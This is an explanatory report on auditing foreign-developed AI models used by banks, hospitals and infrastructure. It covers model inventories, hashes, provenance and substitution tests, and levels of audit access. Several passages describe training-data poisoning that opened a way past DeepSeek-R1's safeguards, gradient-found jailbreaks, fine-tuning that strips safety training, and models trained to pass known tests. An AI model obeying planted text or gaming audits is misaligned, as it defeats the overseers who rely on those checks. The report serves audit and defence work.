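# Auditing foreign AI models in finance, healthcare and infrastructure

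## What a foreign AI model is and what an audit of it must establish

A foreign AI model is one whose developer is established outside the jurisdiction where the model is used, regardless of where the server is. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is foreign in Chicago even when it runs on a server there, and the models of the American company OpenAI are foreign in Utrecht. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether particular claims about the model are true. Banks, hospitals and operators of power or water networks need such audits because they answer to regulators for what their systems do, and those regulators usually have little authority over a company abroad.

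### Weights, training and the system around the model

A language model is physically a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, has 671 billion of them, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who uses which open models.

Training gives the weights their values. The developer's software feeds the model text, compares the word the model predicts next with the word that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the developer stops and the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on narrower material, and any company that holds the weights can do it. For example, Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into a system called Snowdon and built its own document-review model on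 top of that (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). While a model processes an input, it also computes many intermediate values, called activations, which differ for every input and disappear afterwards unless someone records them.

An AI model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody writes it down as rules. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts this with conventional software, where developers write explicit instructions. A security tool can flag an altered line of code, but there is no such line to flag when a model picks up a habit from tampered training data. An auditor can therefore have every weight of a model and still be unable to tell from them what it will do, so audits have to rely heavily on testing.

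The model is also only one part of the system a bank or hospital runs. The rest includes the operator's standing instructions, software that fetches documents for the model, filters on inputs and outputs, permissions to act on other systems, and the people who check the result. UMC Utrecht's *AI Applications in use*, a public list kept by the Dutch university hospital, describes software that pulls relevant documents from a patient's record three working days before certain outpatient appointments. A language model then drafts a summary of the medical history, which the treating clinician corrects before using. The clinician's review might make a mediocre model tolerable, but even an excellent model could do harm if the software fetched the wrong patient's file. Auditors have to state whether they examined the model or the whole system, because a good result for one does not carry over to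 the other.

### Who runs the model

An operator can run a foreign model on its own machines, rent it from a domestic host, or buy it as a service from the foreign developer. This choice determines who controls the model day to day.

| Form of deployment | Who controls updates | Who sees the data | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the operator's own machines | The operator | The operator | The operator |
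| Open-weight model at a domestic host | The host | The host, within its contract | The host |
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, within its contract and its country's law | The developer, or its government |

An operator can run a model in-house only if it is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights, though the training data and code usually stay private. The model file does not change unless the operator changes it. Data also stays on the operator's systems, provided the model has no tools that reach the internet and the file contains no malicious code, since some file formats can carry code that runs on loading. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the food-delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it accepts only secure formats and checks each model file against a cryptographic fingerprint.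 The drawback of running a model in-house is that nobody else supplies fixes. Having the current version also does not guarantee access to later ones. In a joint report of November 2026 with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee noted that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

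With a domestic host, a company under the operator's own law holds the weights and runs the machines. The foreign developer may still have a role. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has been in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its Kimi K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue, and Nolan lists data access and the auditing of usage among the points still open. An auditor would want to read any resulting contract before assuming that Moonshot cannot see how the American-hosted model is used.

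By contrast, the developer of a closed model keeps some control over it even when it runs on another company's cloud. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable them for every customer to comply. Amazon's cloud business also sold access to the models, and Anthropic asked it to revoke that access for "all users in all regions", as The Express Tribune reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

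When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer controls everything and can change the terms. Anthropic, for example, required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026) describes evidence that some American firms pay DeepSeek directly and send data through its servers, so they seem to have accepted a similar dependence on a Chinese company.

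### The claims an audit may have to support

"Is this model safe?" is too vague to audit. An operator or regulator usually needs to establish some of the following claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

- The model that answers is the one the supplier named, in the version the auditor tested.
- It is competent for the stated task, on the kind of data the operator has.
- It resists attack. It keeps to its limits when a user tries to talk it out of them (a jailbreak), or when a document it reads contains hidden instructions (agent hijacking).
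- It treats users alike, doing the same work to the same standard whoever they appear to be.
- It hides no triggered behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular word or circumstance appears.
- It will stay available, on terms the operator can live with, for as long as the operator depends on it.

Privacy is missing from the list because the form of deployment mostly settles it, whatever the weights contain.

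All six claims can fail for a domestic model too. Competence is the clearest example, although a model's foreign origin can matter even there. Evident's *Models for nothing* recounts how an Australian bank used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe 12,000 hours of archive video, and the American model had trouble with the phrase "Crocodile Dundee". Such an error is harmless in an archive but might be serious in the transcript of a call about a disputed loan. The remedy is to test the model on local material, as one would with any supplier.

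Outsiders can tamper with a model whether or not its developer is foreign. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, a lone security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and gave users a way past the model's safety training. Any developer that trains on the public internet is exposed to the same risk.

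Foreign origin makes some of the claims harder to support, partly because of the law that binds the developer. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work. Rules on generative AI from 2023 require models to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and weights. A tester can look directly for the effects of the 2023 rules on equal treatment and political content, but any effects of the intelligence law on hidden behaviour or on data held by a Chinese host would be much harder to see. Remler writes from the standpoint of American national security and concludes that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of the state. The statutes he cites support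 the claim that this is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has used them to alter a particular model. American law also binds American developers, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June.

Regulators also have less power over a foreign developer, or none. If a domestic developer gives an evasive answer about its training data, a regulator or court can often demand the records and punish a refusal. In the congressional investigation, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee spent seven months on Chinese models. The three companies they name as having supplied documents and briefings, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), are all American users of the models.

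Hostile intent is the hardest of these to handle, because an auditor can seldom confirm it or rule it out. The congressional report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" and replies that any AI system presumably has hard-to-detect risks. He is right about detection, since a backdoor is no easier to find in an American model. But tests can't cover everything, and an auditor of a domestic model can also rely on things such as the developer's records, its staff's testimony and its fear of being sued. An auditor of a foreign model has less of this to rely on, and if the developer's government is a rival, that government also has a motive to tamper with the model.

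### An American bank and a European hospital

Suppose an American bank downloads a Qwen model and runs it on its own servers to summarise customer complaints. The bank is hypothetical. The nearest documented case is Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation in Singapore, which had built around 30 internal tools on open-weight models by August 2025, using Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. (In Singapore all three models are foreign.)

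The American bank is in a strong position on several claims because it can fingerprint the file, test it for as long as it likes and look inside it, and because Alibaba cannot see the complaints or turn the model off. Its position is weak on everything that happened before the download, since neither the bank nor its supervisor can make Alibaba explain what went into the training. The threat to the model's availability comes mainly from the US government. A federal order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, as Mint reported in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The two House committees want Chinese models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A commentator quoted in American Banker's *U.S. government, companies reject DeepSeek; should banks?*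 had already warned that a bank could later suffer on purely protectionist grounds, even if the model proved harmless.

UMC Utrecht is in nearly the opposite position. Its outpatient clinicians read summaries written by a language model in a Microsoft Azure environment that the hospital licenses. UMC Utrecht states that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has access to patient data or uses it for training, and an auditor could check the contracts and configuration behind that assurance. Because the model is closed, the hospital can test what it does but cannot inspect its weights. A local data centre does not change who can withdraw the model. The June order did not apply to OpenAI, but an order of the same kind could, and the hospital would have no copy of the model to run itself.

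So the bank can inspect the model but has no way to question the company that made it. The hospital can question its supplier, within the limits of its contract, but can't inspect the model. These gaps would exist whichever countries the companies came from, though how worrying each one is depends partly on how one judges the two governments.

### How common such use is

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes requests on to many models and counts the tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill for. In July 2026 Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that US companies sent through it, according to Bloomberg figures reported in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Park, citing a CNBC investigation, gives 4.5% for the first half of 2025 and a weekly peak of 46% by mid-2026.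 Uren also gives 60%, for August, but that is the share of American requests handled by all open-weight models, "most of them Chinese". These figures don't match exactly, but together they show a steep rise.

They also cover one marketplace, which attracts buyers who shop around. Data from Ramp, an expense-management company, on what its American customers pay for show much more modest use. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that only 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 paid for a model-serving platform, the kind of service that offers open-weight and Chinese models; Nolan gives 6.1% for July. Of the firms in the June figure, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Even fewer companies paid DeepSeek directly. Their share peaked at 0.3% in January 2025 and soon fell to 0.1%, as The Decoder reported from Ramp's data.

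The 60 percent figure is a share of tokens and the 6 percent figure is a share of firms, so both can be right. The median firm on a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, against $10.59 for the median AI-spending business, so a small group of heavy users could account for a lot of traffic. Ramp calls its measure an imperfect proxy because the same platforms also serve American open models. Both measures also miss models that a company downloads and runs on its own hardware, since these generate no OpenRouter traffic and no invoice from a model supplier. This is the form of deployment that matters most for the hypothetical bank.

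Download counts are a rough measure of how widely open models are used. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. They count any request to the server that holds the model file as a download, so automated test software that fetches a small model every night adds to the total every night, while a bank that fetches a model once and copies it internally for 50,000 employees adds only one download. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

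None of these counts separates out banks, hospitals or utilities. Evident's *Banks to AI labs* partly fills this gap for banks. It reports that the number of public use cases naming OpenAI or Anthropic grew by more than 70% in a year across 50 banks that the research firm tracks, but this covers only what banks choose to announce. The evidence for hospitals is mostly single cases, some of them from vendors. For example, Microsoft's *CHU Montpellier* (2025) describes a French university hospital with 12,000 staff that deployed OpenAI's models through Azure.

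An institution may also be using a foreign model that it never chose. Nolan reported that Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools for legal work, trained its newest model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a bank whose lawyers use Harvey's model indirectly relies on Moonshot's weights. Harvey announced this, but much of the use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee. They found these models "already widely used" in the American economy and noted that a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

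## Finding out which model is running and where it came from

An audit result applies only to the model the auditor tested. British inspectors ran into this problem with Huawei when they could not match the source code they had reviewed to the software running in the network. With AI models, the problem can start before the audit, because many companies do not know which models they have.

### An inventory of models in use

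An audit starts with a list of every model in use, including its task, where it runs and who is responsible for it. Procurement records are a good place to start, but they miss open-weight models that staff have downloaded themselves.

The two House committees found that Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen on US-based providers' machines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so an auditor who searched their payments for Chinese AI developers would have found nothing.

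DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. DoorDash evidently keeps some kind of inventory, but cost is a poor guide to a model's importance. A small model that decides which loan applications get a second look might cost less than $5,000 to run, and a bank would still want it in its inventory. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. The estimated replacement time is worth recording for every model, since an operator may have to remove one at short notice.

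Anysphere's case is the most awkward for an auditor because the company presented a product containing a Chinese model as its own. When Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, in March 2026, the announcement did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, VentureBeat reported, by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own machine and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed the base model only later. Until then, a customer's inventory might have read "Composer 2, Anysphere, United States", which correctly describes the purchase but omits the base model's origin. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because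 of geopolitical risk, Mint reported.

These findings rest largely on what the companies told the committees, which called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases show how a model can be missing from the usual records, but not how often this happens in banks, hospitals or utilities, none of which was among the three.

An auditor therefore needs several methods. Suppliers can answer a questionnaire about the models in their products. A scan of the operator's servers can find weight files by their large size and recognisable formats, and network logs can show calls to outside model services. Inspecting traffic as Fynn did takes little effort and occasionally settles the question, but it covers only the traffic between the customer and the vendor's server. It can't show whether the vendor renames the model on that server or calls a second company from it.

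### A bill of materials for each model

A bill of materials lists a product's components and their origins. For an AI model, it would include the base model and its exact version, the developer, any later fine-tuning or compression and who did it, the licence, the host, and the software that goes with the weights. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, already have fields for AI models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees recommended both an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. A bill of materials for Composer 2 would have shown customers that its base model was Kimi K2.5, which Fynn had to discover for himself.

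A bill of materials is weak evidence because the supplier fills it in. A vendor can leave out the base model, or may not know what it is because its own supplier never passed that on. Entries about training data are weaker still when the developer is abroad, since the vendor can only copy what that developer has published. The document still has legal value, because if a domestic vendor signs a contract that includes a false one, the bank has a claim against a company that domestic courts can reach.

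### Hashes of the model's files

An operator running an open-weight model can check part of its bill of materials directly. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The auditor computes the hash of each file before testing, and the operator's server computes it again whenever it loads the model. If the two hashes differ, the server should not start.

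Large models come in many pieces (DeepSeek-R1's weights fill 163 files), so the auditor keeps a list with a hash for each file. The list should also cover the small files supplied with the weights, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into word fragments, and the template that formats a conversation for the model. Editing the template can change the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

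The operator should also compare its hashes with the ones the developer published. This catches a damaged download or a tampered copy from a third party, but it does not help much if an attacker has taken over the page that hosts both the file and the hash. A digital signature protects against this because only the holder of the developer's secret key can produce it. Neither check tests the model's quality, since a developer can also hash and sign a file that contains a backdoor.

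Hashes also stop matching as soon as anyone alters the file, and most deployments alter it. To save memory, engineers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. A version that allows only 16 different values for each group of weights might store 0.4137 as the nearest one, say 0.40. The model usually behaves much as before, but nearly every byte in the file is different. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, often only slightly, but changing even one digit of one weight produces a completely unrelated hash. Even converting the file to another format without changing any weights produces a new hash.

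An auditor can sometimes trace an altered model back to its original. Compression is often repeatable, so if the operator recorded the original file's hash, the compression program and its settings, the auditor can run the same conversion and should get the same file. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because the result depends on the random order of the training examples and on tiny rounding differences between chips. In both cases the auditor still has to test the altered model, because earlier test results apply to a different set of weights.

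### Control of updates

An operator that runs a model on its own machines can simply bar any file from use unless its hash has a test record attached. Someone must also keep the previous version so that the operator can go back to it if the new one performs poorly.

Hosted models are harder to identify. Some services offer a general name that always points to the newest version, along with dated names for fixed versions. An operator that uses the general name can be switched to a version it hasn't tested. A dated name is better, but the host still decides what it refers to and will eventually retire old versions. The contract should therefore require notice of any change to the weights, filters or standing instructions, and enough time to test the replacement.

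The operator can also ask the service the same questions every day and compare the answers over time. This will expose a drastic change, but a small one can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between answers. That variation is also the main difficulty with the statistical tests for hosted models described below.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

When the hash no longer matches, or a vendor will not name its base model, the auditor can test whether the model was derived from a suspected parent. If the weights of both models are available, the auditor compares them layer by layer and checks whether they are more similar than chance would explain. Models trained separately from scratch start with different random weights, so their final weights have no particular relation. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

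A vendor can defeat a simple comparison of weights by shuffling the units inside a layer, which have no natural order, and adjusting the neighbouring layers to match. The model still computes exactly the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. Good tests allow for shuffling. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Their method also gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least this strong between models with independent starting points. A p-value is much better evidence to put before a regulator than a similarity score on an arbitrary scale.

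Customers of a product like Composer 2 can compare its answers with another model's, but not its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only answers. It gives two models the same prompts, counts how often they continue with the same word, and compares that rate with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95% of the models that the test labelled as derived were derived, and it found 80 to 90% of all the derived models. Because it misses some, a negative result can't rule out that a vendor's model is derived from another. The models tested were also small, with at most 4 billion weights. Heavy further training, or a vendor's own instructions and filters, could make a real product harder to trace than these models.

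Both methods need a possible source model to compare against, and neither works well when one model has been trained to imitate another. In early 2025, for example, DeepSeek further trained several Qwen models on text that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. The resulting models' weights derive from Qwen, but much of their reasoning style comes from R1, so comparing weights reveals the link to Qwen and misses the one to R1. An output test might detect the imitation, but two models can also answer alike because they learned from the same public text.

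### Testing whether a host serves the model it names

A bank that rents a model does not have the weights, so it cannot hash them to check which model is running. It sends a request naming a model and trusts the host to use that one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Domestic hosts have as much reason to do this as foreign ones, since the usual motive would be saving money. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, avoided this problem in its work on DeepSeek by running the downloaded weights itself.

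*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the question as a standard problem in statistics. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the service several times each and collects the answers, then does the same with a copy of the model known to be genuine. The test asks whether both collections could plausibly have come from one source. With about ten answers per prompt, the best version had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, power being the probability that a test detects a real difference. When the researchers applied it to commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.)

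The 11 providers weren't necessarily cheating. Compressing a model's weights also changes its answers, and a host may have done so openly. The finding still matters to an auditor, because test results from the original weights might not hold for those endpoints.

When a model's weights are secret, auditors can use the developer's own service as the genuine copy for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official services with three "shadow" providers, which sell unofficial access to well-known models. At one provider, the answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones on sets of mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a provider's service is honest, since the test covers only the samples examined.

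Honest hosts also differ in their settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often changes in such settings triggered its test. The test flagged a complete change of base model 78% of the time and a small change of temperature 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the model was the same and only its reasoning effort had changed between minimal and high. An operator might well want to know about that change, but it would be wrong to accuse the host of swapping the model.

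*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles both honest settings and partial substitution, where the host diverts only some of the requests. The auditor needs a genuine copy of the weights and sends each prompt once. The genuine model then reads each returned answer and computes how improbable every word was, given the words before it. For a whole answer the score is

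$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of word fragment $t$ (a number that grows as the fragment becomes less probable), $H_t$ is the average surprisal to expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. An answer from the genuine model should score near zero. One from another model may contain words that the genuine model would hardly ever choose, and these push the score up.

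Next, the auditor finds the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, because they shift all the answers together, but a swapped answer still stands out. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest host would produce. The auditor sets that limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

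The company tried this on 26 ordinary endpoints for two open models, one from Alibaba and one from Google. The test wrongly flagged an endpoint running the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request style. An audit of that size cost less than 16 US cents in service charges and took up to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The company's adapted versions of two older tests, including model equality testing, detected nothing at 10%, but this result deserves some caution because the company was comparing its own test with competing ones.

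If a bank audited the worst of those endpoints every month, a false-alarm rate of 6.9% would give it about a 58% chance of at least one false accusation in a year, assuming the results were independent. After a flag, the bank should test again and question the host before terminating a contract. The 26 endpoints exclude 10 others that used heavily compressed weights, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. A bank that buys through a marketplace might get one of those.

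### How many requests an auditor needs

Suppose a host secretly sends a random 5% of a bank's requests to a cheaper model. Each request has a 95% chance of reaching the right model, so the chance that all $n$ requests do is $0.95^n$. An auditor who sends 59 requests therefore has about a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer from the cheaper model, and one who sends 90 has about a 99% chance.

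These small numbers assume that the auditor can recognise every swapped answer on sight. If only one in five is recognisable, the effective rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the auditor needs 299 requests for the same 95% chance. Answers from the original model sometimes look odd too, so a single odd answer proves little, and the auditor has to count odd answers, as *API-TAIL* does.

Its results show that the test can receive swapped answers and still fail to recognize them. If 5% of answers are swapped, a batch of 200 requests will almost certainly include some, about ten on average. Yet the test's power at that rate ranged from 0 to 96% across the 16 combinations, with a median of about 55%. Power was generally highest when the substitute came from another family of models. When an older Qwen release replaced a newer one of the same size, power never exceeded 19%. More requests usually help,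 but in one combination the test still detected nothing with 400 requests and a 10% swap rate.

The calculation also assumes that the host swaps models at random. A dishonest host could avoid swapping when a request looks like a test, a tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses as benchmark evasion. It could also swap only at busy hours or for long documents. The auditor can best counter this by sending requests that resemble the bank's real ones, from the bank's normal account, throughout the day.

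Closed models are harder for an auditor to identify. *API-TAIL* needs the weights, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many other techniques assume access that hosted services do not give. Its own approach relies on the short reasoning summaries that some services show users. UMC Utrecht could compare the answers from its Azure environment with those from OpenAI's own service, but the comparison would show no difference if both companies changed the model together.

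### Proof of which model produced an answer

Cryptography can let an auditor check which weights produced an answer instead of guessing from the text. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that it cannot later change. For each answer, it then computes a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that request. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, so in principle this suits a foreign developer that wants to keep its model secret.

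The obstacle is computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, though the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1 has about fifty times as many weights. No bank could wait that long for every answer, but the host might only have to keep records and prove the answers that the auditor later picks at random. The host would have to commit to its records before it learned which answers had been picked. With a valid proof, the auditor no longer has to recognise a swapped answer by its style, so the simple calculation applies again, and 59 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a host that swaps 5% of its answers. At 15 minutes each, those proofs would take just under 15 hours of computing for the 13-billion-weight model.

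A cheaper alternative puts the trust in hardware. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area, measure the software and weights that the host loaded, and sign the measurement with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. A customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the audited model. Zhu, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that running in this protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. (Their work comes from Phala Network, which sells such services.)

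The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which for a European or Asian hospital is probably another foreign company. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. Someone with those keys can forge the signed measurement. The attack can also undermine Nvidia's protected mode. It requires physical access to the server, which outside hackers seldom have, but a dishonest host could carry it out because the machine is in its own building.

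## What each level of access lets an auditor see

Once an auditor knows which model is running, the next limit is how much of it they can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) divides access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the model. An auditor can have white-box access without outside-the-box access. For example, an auditor of a foreign open-weight model usually has the whole model but very little information about how the developer made it.

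### Black-box and grey-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. UMC Utrecht could use it to compare 500 of its model's summaries with the patients' files and count how many left out an allergy. The hospital would learn how the model behaves on records like those 500, but much less about unusual ones. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets miss failures such as jailbreaks and backdoors. The auditor also can't see the separate parts of a system. If a hosted service refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and the host could remove a filter without changing the model.

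Even access to a hosted model's API, the channel through which software sends it requests, carries some risk for the developer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research in which people used an API to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train an imitation. But any paying customer can try these things, so giving an auditor the same access adds little risk.

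Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, most often the probability that the model gave each possible word. Suppose a bank's model sorts complaints into "urgent" and "routine", and the auditor submits one complaint under two different customer names. The model gives "urgent" a probability of 90% for the first name and 80% for the second. A service that always returns the most likely word will answer "urgent" both times. If the service draws words at random according to their probabilities, the auditor has to submit each version about 100 times before the difference begins to stand out from chance. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs to submit each version only once. The developer also gives away more information with each answer, which makes the model easier to imitate.

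### White-box access

White-box access lets the auditor read the weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model. A gradient measures how the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. A program can use gradients to search for an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images because a word can't change by a small amount, but Casper and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. Some of them produce apparent nonsense that no human tester would think of typing. Attacks developed on an open model have also worked against closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so an auditor with only black-box access to a model can use attacks developed on another.

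An auditor with access to a model's activations can test whether they contain information about a user that the model's answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. The auditor trains a small classifier to predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than similar-looking answers, though a better classifier might have succeeded. A classifier that succeeds doesn't prove unequal treatment, because the model may contain the information without using it.

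Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the developer trained the model not to display. It also lets a bank see how easily someone could undo the model's safeguards. In several experiments, fine-tuning on only a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo them.

A developer that gives an auditor full white-box access to a closed model is in effect handing over its product, and it can't recall a leaked copy. Alibaba and DeepSeek don't face this risk when auditors examine models they have already published.

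### What open weights leave out

A bank that downloads Qwen can use every technique described so far. But it can't inspect the training data, the training code, the developer's internal test results or the reasons for its design choices, because the weights don't contain them. Casper and colleagues say that evaluating data and methods requires outside-the-box access, even when the auditor has the whole model.

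If Qwen scores 95% when the bank tests it on a published set of accounting problems, an auditor with the missing material could check whether the training data included the answers. Records of where the data came from would also help the auditor look for the kind of tampering Banerjee and Aarne describe. The developer's test results would point the auditor to known weaknesses. Documents about the people who rated the model's answers during training might explain why it handles some groups of customers badly.

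Logs from a deployed system record what the model did with real users, including on requests that no auditor thought to test. A bank running its own copy keeps its own logs, but it can't see what went wrong at the developer's other customers. The developer's staff can explain how they assembled a dataset or why they dropped a test, and an auditor can ask two of them the same question and compare the answers.

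A developer that shares its training data and other records risks exposing trade secrets. It also risks lawsuits, because the data may contain personal information or copyrighted books, and an auditor's findings could be used as evidence. Developers therefore have good reason to refuse, and a regulator in another country may have no legal power to compel them. When a developer does cooperate, the auditor has to check that the records are complete and belong to the model in question, including that the published weights came from the training data provided.

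### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone can't support a rigorous audit. A language model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Tests can reveal failures, but they can't prove there are none without further assumptions. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

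Casper and colleagues conclude from this that audit reports should state what access the auditor had, and that audits calling for more scrutiny need white-box and outside-the-box access. They are also wary of letting developers choose the type of access. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that methods such as input/output testing would always be better than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

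Cen and Alur take a more favourable view of black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They treat it as the minimum for an informative audit and value it because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model and exposes less of the developer's intellectual property. They also argue that black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This seems right for the inputs tested, provided the host treats the auditor like any other customer, which a dishonest host might not do.

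The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also ask when an auditor needs more access. They differ mainly on how much an auditor gains from it in practice. Casper and colleagues admit that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. An auditor with access to the internals may therefore learn little from them.

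### How much more access helped in three tests

Goyal, Cen and a third colleague measured the benefit of greater access directly. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. They varied the probe's access to the model, its number of queries and its size in parameters, using size to represent the auditor's computing power. The lowest level of access gave only the model's answer. The next added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and later levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

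Fairness was the first task. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which makes a yes-or-no decision from five numbers, and asked the probe to estimate the gap

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for person $x$ and $a$ records which of two groups the person belongs to. If a bank's model approves 62% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.07.

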